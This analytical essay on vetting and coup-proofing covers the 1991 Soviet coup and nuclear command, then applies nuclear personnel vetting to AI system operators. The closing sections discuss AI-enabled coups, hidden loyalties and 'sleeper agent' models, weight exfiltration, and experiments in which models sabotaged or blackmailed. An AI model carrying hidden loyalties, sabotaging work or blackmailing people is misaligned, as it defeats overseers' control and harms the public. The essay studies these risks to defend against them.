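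The size of a trusted group limits how far a ruler can rely on it. The Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belonged, made up about 12 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have provided about 14 men per 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimates that this is far more than peacetime policing needs, but less than the roughly 20 per 1,000 that a serious internal conflict may require. Iraq reached a similar limit when it expanded its Republican Guard after 1987, because Saddam Hussein's inner circle was too small to fill it. The regime began recruiting from other communities and gave more weight to proficiency than it had before.

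The fewer people who control a weapon, the more easily a ruler can fill every post with relatives or followers. Saddam Hussein's tribe was only about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, but it could have supplied ten operators many times over.

The clearest evidence that selecting for political loyalty can hurt military performance comes from the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Egypt and Syria had each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks shortly before the war. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to two armored divisions and its Republican Guards, which it held back, while the divisions that made the first assault fought with older equipment. On the third day, the Guards seem to have lost many of their new tanks in an attack by two battalions, and the Israelis judged their performance "very mediocre".

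This comparison has weaknesses. The two armies fought over different ground, and Syria also had an ordinary military reason to keep its best units in reserve, since it hoped to exploit a breakthrough with them. Iraq provides separate evidence that selecting for loyalty can harm coordination. The Iraqi army's chief of staff at the time said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

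Quinlivan thinks that parallel units, though chosen for loyalty, are often better than regular ones, because their members have newer weapons, higher pay and longer service. The state loses strength mainly because it keeps these units near the capital and makes cooperation difficult. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, similarly uses data on authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 to argue that coup-proofing is more likely to contribute to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because leaders then hesitate to send their best-protected units away to fight.

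A vetting system that selects for loyalty may still produce a skilled crew if the ruler pays well and can choose from many candidates. For anyone worried about unlawful orders, a loyal and skilled crew is more dangerous than a loyal but incompetent one.

### Loyalty questions in US agencies

The distinction between reliability and loyalty was disputed in the United States in 2025. In March, the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was giving employees polygraph tests to find leakers. The department said leaks undermined national security and it would pursue leakers whatever their rank or political standing. In July, *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. The bureau declined to comment on personnel matters.

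An examiner who asks whether employees disclosed an operation is testing whether they followed the rules. Employees can criticize the director in private without breaking any security rule, so screening them on whether they have done so selects for loyalty to him rather than reliability, even if the lie detector is perfect.

A similar problem arose in hiring in May 2025, when the Office of Personnel Management introduced essay questions for applicants to many federal jobs. One asked how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and which of these were significant to them. The office presented the plan as a way to hire capable and patriotic people who would serve the public, and later said agencies would not screen out applicants who left the essays blank. Federal employees' unions sued in November, arguing that the question was a loyalty test.

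The government reasonably argues that civil servants must carry out lawful policies they dislike. But an employer could ask about that directly, for example by having applicants describe a time they carried out a decision they disagreed with. Asking which of the president's orders mean most to them invites applicants to display enthusiasm, which a cynical applicant can do as easily as a sincere one.

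The same month, six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding service members that they "can refuse illegal orders". The Pentagon said the video undermined discipline, and it moved to punish one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy officer. Kelly sued the defense secretary in January 2026. Military law already requires troops to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether reminding troops of this duty encourages lawful conduct or disobedience.

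### How many refusals stop an order

The protection offered by a crew's willingness to refuse unlawful orders depends on how many members must act to carry one out. Suppose a ruler sends an unlawful order to ten operators who decide independently whether to obey, and all ten must act for it to succeed. If each has a 30 percent chance of refusing, all ten comply about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10). If the ruler has selected for loyalty and cut that chance to 5 percent, all ten comply about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10).

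The result changes completely if any two willing operators are enough.

| Chance that each operator refuses | All ten comply | At least two comply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | more than 99.99% |
| 30% | 3% | 99.99% |
| 80% | less than 0.001% | 62% |
| 90% | less than 0.001% | 26% |

Individual conscience is a dependable check on power only where each person holds a veto. If any two operators can carry out the order, it is almost certain to succeed whether each has a 5 or a 30 percent chance of refusing, so the ruler hardly needs to select for loyalty. Even if each had an 80 percent chance of refusing, at least two would more likely than not comply.

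American missile silos fell in between. A launch needed only two control centers, so one crew could not stop two others from launching just by declining to turn its keys. It could do more by sending the command to block them. Slate likewise points out that the missiles of a launch officer who refused alone would be a small part of a very large attack.

Vetoes also block lawful orders. If each of ten operators had a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing a valid order, at least one would refuse about 18 percent of the time. That failure rate could be unacceptable for a nuclear deterrent, and it expresses the Air Force's concern about Hering in numbers. A wrongful refusal would do much less harm if the decision could wait a day while someone checked the law.

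If all ten operators follow one patron's lead, they effectively have one veto rather than ten. A ruler can also weaken a veto by replacing whoever uses it, as the Russian army did when it transferred the officer Anton to an assault brigade. If 30 percent of people would refuse, a ruler who could replace each refuser at once would need to approach only about 14 people, on average, to find ten who would comply.

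## The vetting body as a source of power

A ruler who wants to replace operators who refuse his orders has to find out who they are, and he will probably ask the vetting body, the office or service that decides who may hold sensitive posts. It knows things about the operators that he can't easily check, so he depends on its honesty as well as theirs.

### How vetters gain power

Investigators look for debts, affairs and heavy drinking because a foreign spy could use them for blackmail, but the investigators can use them the same way. A vetting officer who discovers a missile technician's gambling debts gains power over him by not reporting them, because the technician knows he will keep his job only as long as the officer stays quiet. Reporting the debts would remove the technician from his post and end the officer's hold on him.

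A veto over careers also affects people with nothing to hide, because an ambitious officer has good reason not to offend whoever will review their next promotion. Some vetters may sell their approval, as the Pentagon suspects Miao Hua did in China.

Vetters can also fill posts with their own clients without formally choosing anyone. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for ten posts, 20 of them are clients of the head of vetting, and commanders pick at random from those who pass. If everyone passes, about two posts go to clients. If the vetters pass every client but reject three-quarters of the others, clients make up half of the remaining 40 and get about five posts. Favoritism would be hard to prove from any single rejection, since a determined investigator can find something against most people. A strict official standard makes the favoritism easier to hide, because people expect most candidates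 to fail.

Finally, if a ruler hears about the custodians only from the vetters, the vetters can make a sound commander look dangerous or hide a plot. Most vetting guards against trouble from the lower ranks. After the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the arms control expert Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that people usually worried about terrorists or "a mad battery commander", but the coup had raised the danger of losing control at the top.

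### What the KGB controlled in August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Foros, Crimea. They announced that he was ill, named Vice President Gennady Yanaev acting president and set up an Emergency Committee to rule the country. The coup attempt collapsed three days later. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who had headed the KGB since 1988, was one of its leaders, and Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov took part.

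The KGB watched the armed forces, guarded Gorbachev, ran his communications and supplied much of his information. A Russian parliamentary commission later investigated the KGB's role in the 1991 coup, and the transcripts appear in *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup*. Sergei Stepashin, who had led a separate state inquiry, testified that his team had examined hundreds of documents the KGB sent to Gorbachev and other leaders. He said that in all of them the KGB argued that the country could not keep order without emergency measures, and that in some it misrepresented the situation in the armed forces. In June 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *KGB Chief Sees CIA Plot at Work*, KGB chief Kryuchkov told a closed session of parliament that the CIA was plotting to break up Soviet society.

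Stepashin thought the reports had persuaded part of the leadership, but said Gorbachev should have checked them. His team also found that the KGB had bugged Russian President Boris Yeltsin and many members of parliament. During the coup, the KGB even bugged Yanaev, whom Kryuchkov had helped make acting president but evidently did not trust. Investigators found Kryuchkov's personal surveillance orders in the safe of Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who had joined the plot.

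By then Kryuchkov had also taken command of three airborne divisions, and the KGB had its own elite unit, Group Alfa. Because the KGB combined surveillance with many other powers, the events of August 1991 can't show what a body that only vetted people could have done.

### The nuclear briefcases

Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase was a portable terminal that let him authorize the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony about it that Russian prosecutors collected. Three officers were on duty with the briefcase in a guesthouse about 100 meters from Gorbachev's house. They took orders only from him, but the KGB controlled the gates and the telephone lines.

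At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, their lines went dead. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that this was as it should be and would last 24 hours. The next morning, KGB border guards turned away the officer who had come to change the shift. He and his colleagues learned about the coup from a transistor radio the guards gave them.

Viktor Boldyrev, the General Staff colonel in charge of the briefcase officers, could not telephone his men from Moscow until a deputy chairman of the KGB allowed it. The General Staff then ordered the officers back, and they flew to Moscow that evening with the terminal, whose memory had been erased.

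Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had their own briefcases, and Tsypkin counts both as supporters of the coup. Accounts differ on whether they could have launched a strike. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defense industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president.

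Testimony in the US Senate suggests how Boldyrev and Maslyukov could both be right. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, said that the president, the defense minister and the chief of staff all had to authorize a nuclear strike, except in retaliation, when launching was more automatic. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991) reports that the heads of the services that operated the weapons also had to approve. Boldyrev may have been describing a first strike, and Maslyukov a response to an attack.

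The two remaining briefcases probably stopped working as well. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper he had changed the codes and made all three useless. Moiseyev had a strong reason to say so after the coup failed, but Tsypkin also concludes that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. There is no evidence that Yanaev received a briefcase.

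The briefcases, however, mattered less than they seemed to. They sent an authorization, while separate codes enabled the missiles to fire. An unnamed Western analyst told The Moscow Times that the military could physically enable most of its weapons without authorization.

### How the commanders behaved

Much therefore depended on the commanders of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the Navy and the Air Force. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who testified alongside Pavlov, said the three had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He thought the Soviet controls were stricter than any other country's, but found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle was individual commanders' opposition.

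Their motives are unclear. Tsypkin suggests that senior officers did not want to hand control to a drunken vice president and then face Gorbachev's revenge or Yeltsin's anger. If so, they acted out of caution rather than principle, and might have acted differently if the coup had looked likely to succeed. Their agreement also went untested, since none of these accounts describes a launch order from the plotters.

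Kryuchkov seems to have had less power over the three commanders than over Gorbachev. The KGB's officers and informers inside the armed forces did not stop the commanders from reaching their agreement, but the KGB isolated Gorbachev within minutes. General Staff officers also let the KGB interfere with their chain of command, which Tsypkin attributes to decades of fear of the secret police. That explanation is plausible, though officers with dead telephones and armed guards at the gate had few other options.

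Kryuchkov could not fully rely on his own people either. Stepashin estimated that about 70 percent of the KGB's regional offices in Russia did not support the coup, and said many officers had quietly sabotaged their orders. He was by then a deputy minister of the service that replaced the KGB, so he had reason to describe its staff favorably.

The coup also failed because ordinary commanders held back. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) finds that they were willing to send troops into position but reluctant to use them. Large crowds around the Russian parliament convinced Yazov that an assault would cause terrible bloodshed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa succeeded more often when the central military leadership supported them. The Soviet coup failed even though the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff supported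 it.

Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev on September 2 about control of the nuclear weapons and came away unconvinced, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Gorbachev had been a prisoner during the coup, so he could hardly have known from his own experience who controlled them.

### Breaking up the KGB

After the coup, the government took the airborne divisions, Group Alfa and government communications away from the KGB. Yeltsin later divided the rest among several agencies. President Vladimir Putin returned some of these parts, including electronic eavesdropping, to the KGB's main successor, the FSB. He kept the leaders' bodyguards, communications and wartime bunkers under separate organizations that answer directly to the president.

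An FSB chief would therefore find it much harder to move against the president as Kryuchkov did, but the change does not protect anyone else from the president. Tsypkin warned that if Putin relied mainly on the bureaucracy and control of television, the nuclear weapons might be no more secure than his own hold on power.

The armed forces also had to decide whom to remove. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the Air Force commander who became defense minister after the coup, described the process in testimony published in *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996). Nearly everyone had obeyed Yazov's order to raise their forces' readiness, and Shaposhnikov did not hold this against them. He removed 30 senior officers who had gone further, for instance by holding meetings in support of the Emergency Committee or penalizing subordinates who would not support it.

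This was a fairly good standard because it depended on officers' actions rather than their opinions. But Shaposhnikov was judging colleagues after a struggle in which he had taken a side. A commission that included members of parliament reviewed the officers' conduct, so outsiders saw some of the evidence.

He also required parliament and the president to approve troop movements, and both the armed forces' commander and the chief of the General Staff to sign off on them. The two signatures would not have stopped the coup, since Yazov and Moiseyev held roughly those posts and were on the same side. Requiring parliament's approval might have made it harder for officers to treat the plotters' orders as lawful.

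### One strong service or several rivals

Gorbachev's dependence on the KGB suggests that a ruler should divide such work among rival agencies, but comparative research finds drawbacks to both dividing and unifying it. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens argues that autocrats face a "coercive dilemma". Fragmented services that recruit from narrow social groups protect against a coup, while a unified service that recruits broadly is better at controlling popular unrest. An autocrat can't maximize protection against both, so he must decide which he fears more.

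She studied Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea in detail and, according to H-Diplo/ISSF, considered Iraq, East Germany and Chile more briefly. Researchers studying secret police usually lack records, but she told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that democratization in the 1980s made it possible to obtain new documents and interview people in her three main countries. This evidence lets her trace how rulers' fears shaped their agencies, though three cases in one region can't establish how common the pattern is elsewhere.

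Greitens, quoted in the blog post *Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma* (2017), writes that a security service designed to control the population has better intelligence and notices changing threats sooner than a coup-proofed one. It also has reason to rely more on surveillance and targeted arrests than on violence. For custodial vetting, this suggests that splitting the work among rival bodies could leave each with incomplete information.

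The KGB shows a limit to that argument. It was large and unified enough to know a great deal about the country, and its chief, Kryuchkov, used this position to mislead Gorbachev. The chief of a well-informed service may still be unwilling to report what it finds, and a ruler with no other source cannot easily notice.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarized police or other security forces outside military command. She compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She also examined 16 coup attempts closely, 12 of which failed. Earlier research had often looked only at rulers who survived, which can make any precaution they took seem effective.

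De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. It does so mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. Members of a rival force may resist because they expect a new regime to disband or demote them.

However, counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has a 5 percent chance of facing a coup attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed. His chance of losing power to a coup within ten years is about 22 percent. If he creates a rival force that cuts the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, his ten-year risk falls to about 15 percent, but his first-year risk rises from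 2.5 to 3 percent.

The type of force may matter too. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, coup attempts were more common after states created new militias or intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. A new vetting agency would resemble an intelligence service more than a guard unit, though De Bruin did not study vetting separately.

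Armed rivals also make it more likely that a coup attempt will turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated. In a state with nuclear weapons, a civil war could be worse than a successful coup, because custodians might have to choose between two armed sides.

De Bruin's results don't prove that new forces cause coup attempts. Rulers who already expect a coup may be more likely to create such forces, and she acknowledges that her data can't rule this out. Jerg Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, writes that his research left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which he considers consistent with her findings.

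Timing may help explain how the Soviet government broke up the KGB. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their security forces despite the risk of retaliation, starting from research suggesting that timing is essential. Kryuchkov's KGB was weakest just after its own coup failed. A year earlier, an attempt to take away its troops and communications might have provoked the coup.

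### The American commander as vetter

The United States avoids a KGB-style monopoly on vetting by giving the decision to the line commander. In the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), doctors advise, a superior reviews each removal, and the person removed gets written reasons. No separate security service has a veto over the whole force, and a commander at one missile base can't place loyalists at another.

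The Department of Defense also forbids the military services to add their own requirements, which should make it hard for one of them to introduce a test of political loyalty. The ban still leaves some room for additions, because the services write their own procedures, and the Air Force has used its own to tighten the rules on interim certification.

The same design has a serious weakness, because a certifying official has a motive to overlook the problems of people the unit needs on duty, as shortages during the Cold War showed.

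A ruler can also gain the vetting power by replacing the commanders who hold it. To control a ten-person crew, he would need to install only a certifying official and a reviewing official. The certifying official could remove anyone, and the reviewing official could approve the removal. They would have to give written reasons, but "loss of confidence" is a valid reason and almost impossible to disprove. An appeal for reinstatement would end with the head of the service, whom the president appoints.

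Changing the makeup of a large force through vetting takes many appointments, and other people would notice. The Pentagon also collects yearly figures on decertifications and warns the services about bad trends, so a purge of hundreds would show up in the figures. A small crew has less protection. A ruler who removed one member of a ten-person crew each year would replace half of it in five years, and no single year would look strange.

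### Checking the vetters

States have tried several ways to limit the power of vetters, though rarely together.

| Safeguard | Where it has been tried | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies investigate and decide | Both US programs | One ruler may appoint the heads of all of them |
| Appeals to someone outside management | US Energy Department | Rejected candidates can't use them |
| Legislative audit | GAO's reviews; the Russian inquiry of 1991–92 | Depends on records and political support |
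| Vetting of the vetters | PRP certifying officials | The reviewing official may be exempt |
| Fixed terms | FBI director | A president can dismiss the director early |

Dividing the work probably helps most against blackmail and favoritism. In the US system, one office investigates, another decides on security clearances, and the commander decides on certification. An investigator who hides a technician's debts therefore can't guarantee that the technician will keep his post. The Energy Department divides the evaluation among more people. According to the rulemaking notice for the Code of Federal Regulations, it also published its draft rules and received 212 written comments before adopting them in 2004. Employees therefore knew the criteria and could object to them.

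Appeals protect people who have lost a post, but they do little to stop vetters from filling a crew with clients by quietly rejecting other candidates. Nor will anyone appeal against a client's admission. A second office could detect such rejections by re-examining a random sample of rejected candidates without knowing the first office's decision. If it would have passed most of them, someone should ask why the first office rejected them. The Air Force similarly reviewed its rejected guards in 2016, but it was checking its own decisions and the rules had changed.

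To oversee a vetting body, a legislature needs its own copies of the vetting records and members who don't work for that body. GAO's auditors could question drug decisions in 1992 because they had the files. Russian investigators had less to work with because KGB leaders had ordered the destruction of many documents about the coup. Stepashin chaired the parliamentary committee that oversaw the security services while he was a deputy minister in one of them. When the parliamentary commission began tracing Communist Party and KGB money, Yevgeny Primakov, the head of foreign intelligence, persuaded the speaker of parliament to shut it down.

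The PRP vets its certifying officials, but the reviewing official does not have to hold a PRP position unless other duties require it, so the person who approves removals may never have gone through the program. Pakistan made a similar mistake for some years by leaving the heads of its nuclear organizations out of its screening.

Fixed terms are the least tested of these safeguards in nuclear vetting. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term by law, but President Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. A term that a president can't cut short would give a vetter more independence, but it would also have prevented Gorbachev from dismissing Kryuchkov. A state that offers such a term therefore needs a way to remove a vetter who abuses that protection, preferably with the agreement of both the ruler and the legislature.

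## Applying nuclear vetting to the crews of state AI systems

Before a state can vet a crew, it has to decide which posts need vetting. For nuclear weapons this is fairly easy, because the list starts with the people who can reach a weapon or its codes. It is harder for an AI system, which has no single object to guard. Suppose a dozen people at a tax agency run a system that chooses which returns to audit, work that once took thousands of officials. Several of them could direct audits at donors to the opposition party without opening a tax return.

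### The posts that matter

Six powers over such a system would let someone misuse it or hide the misuse.

| Power over | How its holder could abuse the tax system |
|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to treat the party's donors as likely cheats |
| Instructions | Tell it to examine those donors more closely |
| Access | Open an account for someone with no right to one |
| Weights | Copy the model and run it elsewhere without its restrictions |
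| Logs | Erase the record of any of these acts |
| Shutdown | Stop the audits, or keep others from stopping them |

The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. Training changes them, which can take weeks. The instructions are text that the model receives before each task, and an operator can rewrite them in minutes.

The PRP's distinction between critical and controlled posts would be hard to keep. A clerk who only opens accounts and knows little about the model seems to hold a controlled post, yet anyone the clerk wrongly gives an administrator's account may gain the other five powers too. The agency would do better to treat a post with any of the six powers as critical.

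Ordinary users don't need this level of vetting. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI testing group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service, has reached over 1.3 million users. That is about eleven times as many people as the PRP certified in 1975. However, Pentagon staff can build their own AI agents on GenAI.mil, and a user whose agent does work for a whole office has some of an operator's power over it.

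Some of the people with these powers may not work for the state. If the tax agency buys its model, the supplier's employees have already trained it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a national security system without the government's knowledge and approval. That limits what a supplier can do after delivery, but it can't undo something the supplier's staff trained into the model beforehand.

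### How a few operators could concentrate power

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a ruler could replace soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order. They describe three ways in which this could lead to a coup:

- a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader;
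- someone secretly trains a system to serve one person, and it passes the hidden loyalty on to the systems it helps build;
- a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design.

Researchers have deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. This shows that hidden behavior is possible, but no executive or politician is publicly known to have planted it in a model.

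Vetting could help most against an AI system that is openly loyal to a leader, since a crew would have to install the leader's instructions and might refuse. It would help less against a hidden loyalty that the crew never discovers. It would do almost nothing about leaders who keep the best systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI projects, and these people would normally choose the vetters.

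Commenters raised several objections when the report's summary appeared on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. One suggested that leaders could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to install their own allies at AI companies. A ruler who wanted a personally loyal crew could abuse vetting in the same way, by describing a purge as a security measure. Another commenter worried about hackers who impersonate a trusted operator. Background checks would not stop someone who used a vetted operator's stolen password.

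A more radical objection was that preventing human coups might do harm. If a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of the future's value but rule out an AI takeover, which would destroy all of it, then the human takeover is the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10 percent. A defender of the report replied that people who use AI to seize power must trust it while few others are supervising it, which would make an AI takeover easier. Many safeguards, such as audits for hidden loyalties, would also reduce both dangers. The reply is persuasive for those safeguards, but a measure that helped only against human plotters would need a separate defense.

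Rapid progress may also prevent anyone from keeping the best systems to themselves. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It predicts that competitors will catch up quickly and that a smaller group will then be able to disrupt a government. This matters less for a state's own systems, because a rival company that matched the tax agency's model would still lack the agency's records and its legal power to audit people.

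### What developers and governments do now

Staff at AI companies often go through less vetting than nuclear guards do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and employment. Such a check would find a fraud conviction but could easily miss large debts or regular contact with a foreign intelligence service.

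Government employees who work with AI on classified networks need security clearances, which mainly determine what secrets they may see. The PRP also certifies people for access to a nuclear weapon, but as far as is publicly known, no government has a similar certification for people who can change an AI system.

The most drastic recent restriction on AI staff did not involve vetting individuals. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. For those 18 days, foreign employees lost access regardless of their records, and the controls did not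 require anyone to check American employees for problems such as debt.

A week before that letter, the White House gave agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, so that help is optional for both sides.

Everything beyond this is still a proposal. A proposal in Just Security would match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also face questions about foreign travel, contacts and financial ties. The strictest scrutiny, including continuous vetting, would go to the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards.

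The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. SL5 means security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The first draft, published in March with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, has five levels of vetting. The lowest requires baseline checks, while the top two include interviews with the person and with references. Only people at the highest level could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest vetting that private companies can feasibly do, but leave open whether it would be enough without the government's help.

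In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) examined how the government might provide that help. They studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well if leadership, security requirements, compliance checks or enforcement was weak. Their four options for AI range from binding standards under a new federal institute to voluntary cooperation, which they rate lowest for security. They put wider access to government vetting under voluntary cooperation. Under that option, the government could vet a company's engineers without ever learning what the company did about the ones who failed, the same problem American auditors had with the polygraphs the United States gave Russia.

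Experts disagree about how much vetting matters. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked adapting government clearances for AI staff tenth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights did make the top ten for importance. The experts may have seen vetting as a cheap supplement to technical controls, much as nuclear engineers preferred locks in 1961.

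The PRP's US citizenship requirement would be especially limiting in AI. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share. The rule would still shrink an already small pool of specialists. A rule about foreign contacts would exclude fewer people and would also apply to citizens.

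State law is another obstacle. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, gives employees the right to request a copy of some background reports that outside firms prepare on them. A security specialist told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but it would also give government vetters a veto over private employment, and an engineer could lose a job for reasons that neither the engineer nor the employer ever sees.

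### Which nuclear mechanisms carry over

Designating posts carries over well to AI crews, but the list would need more frequent updates. A missile crew member's duties stay much the same for years, while an AI operator's permissions may change every week. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes "privilege creep", in which employees move to new roles but keep their old access. Instead of an annual review like the PRP's, an AI agency could use software to compare everyone who holds any of the six powers with the people it has certified every night.

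Nuclear entry screening is only partly suited to AI crews. Checks on debt, crime and foreign ties are as useful for AI operators as for missile crews, and no better at predicting a rare betrayal. The medical rules matter less, because a sober colleague can review a drunk programmer's change before it takes effect, while a drunk technician can damage a warhead in seconds. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organizations after joining, which limits what any entry check can do, although people who join as spies may just be better at staying hidden. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats thorough vetting as useful evidence that a company's staff have no motive to cause harm, but warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the danger from foreign agents.

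Continuing evaluation would have to depend more on computer records and less on a commander's direct observation, because someone who retrains a model from home may meet a supervisor only twice a month. The state could require the crew to work together at a secure site, as the SL5 draft does for the most sensitive access. Operators also leave a far more complete record of their work than missile crews do, because a computer can log every command.

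A log shows what an operator did but not why. The operator who targets the party's donors might describe the change as an update to the fraud indicators, and a reviewer could read every line of the change without noticing anything wrong. Testing the model before and after the change would reveal more. Suppose the old version audits 1 percent of donors and the new one audits 2 percent. If the testers run 10,000 donors' returns through both versions, audits will rise from about 100 to about 200, which is far too large a difference to be chance. With only 200 returns, audits would rise from about two to four, which could easily be chance. The testers would also need to think of comparing donors with other taxpayers.

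The two-person rule has a similar weakness, since the second person may not understand what the first is doing. In a missile silo, both officers know what turning a key means. Theft is also harder to notice, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, while guards can see that a stolen warhead is gone. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place that holds the weights, which would work even if the vetting had failed completely. If the weights took up one terabyte and the connection allowed one megabit per second, copying them out would take about three months.

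Peer reporting is probably the part of nuclear vetting that would work least well for AI crews. Nuclear colleagues often kept quiet about each other even when they worked in the same launch center and went to the same bar, and people who work remotely have fewer chances to notice anything. The crew would still be well placed to report improper orders from above. Reports in the PRP mostly go to the crew's own commander, who may be the person giving the order, so an AI crew would need a channel to someone the commander can't dismiss. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their option with binding standards, though few people would probably use a new channel until it had protected someone.

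Removing an AI operator is quicker but less final than removing a missile officer. The agency can cancel the operator's accounts within minutes, but the operator may have kept a copy of the weights or left a hidden instruction in the system, whereas a decertified missile officer leaves the missile behind. If an operator made five changes a week for two years, the agency would have to recheck about 500 of them, which it could do only if it had kept every earlier version of the model and its instructions. The highest levels in the SL5 draft also impose restrictions after a person leaves, which the PRP does not do.

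In principle, AI organizations could easily adopt independent review of removals, but they may have nobody independent to do it. In the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager approves its secure facilities. Letting the same office approve removals would be like letting the certifying official also act as the reviewing official. A state agency would have a similar problem if only the people running the system understood it.

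### When the insider is the model

Even if every member of the crew were honest and sober, the AI system could still cause harm by itself. A model may have learned a goal that nobody intended, or someone at the supplier may have given it a hidden one. Background checks on the operators would not reveal either kind of goal.

AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, but most American rules on insider risk apply only to "a person" or to "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the government to treat models in sensitive posts as insiders. Their memo recommends testing each model under conditions like those of its intended job, monitoring it continuously, and defining in advance which behavior would disqualify it. These steps parallel the certification, continuing evaluation and decertification of nuclear personnel.

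Martin and Mercer make a similar proposal but are more cautious about the comparison. They divide personnel security into measures taken before an organization trusts someone and measures taken afterward. A document describing how a developer built and tested a model could work somewhat like a résumé, and investigators could check the model's training data for contamination as they check a person's associates. Once the model is in use, monitoring software could look for unusual behavior. But a model has no debts, and an employer can't threaten it with prison. They also admit that the evidence about insider risk is "flimsy" for both people and AI.

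The memo goes too far when it calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The agency can run the same test on a model 10,000 times with small variations, which it cannot do with a person. It can also go back to last month's version of the model. Most of the memo's examples of sabotage and blackmail come from experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not behave that way in use.

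Models are worse than people in one respect, though, because copies of one model share the same flaws. A thousand copies doing the work of a thousand officials are like a crew whose members all follow one patron, and a second copy can't independently check the first. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check each other, and the White House has told national security agencies to buy from several suppliers for other reasons. Such checks help only to the extent that the models differ, which is hard to know if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

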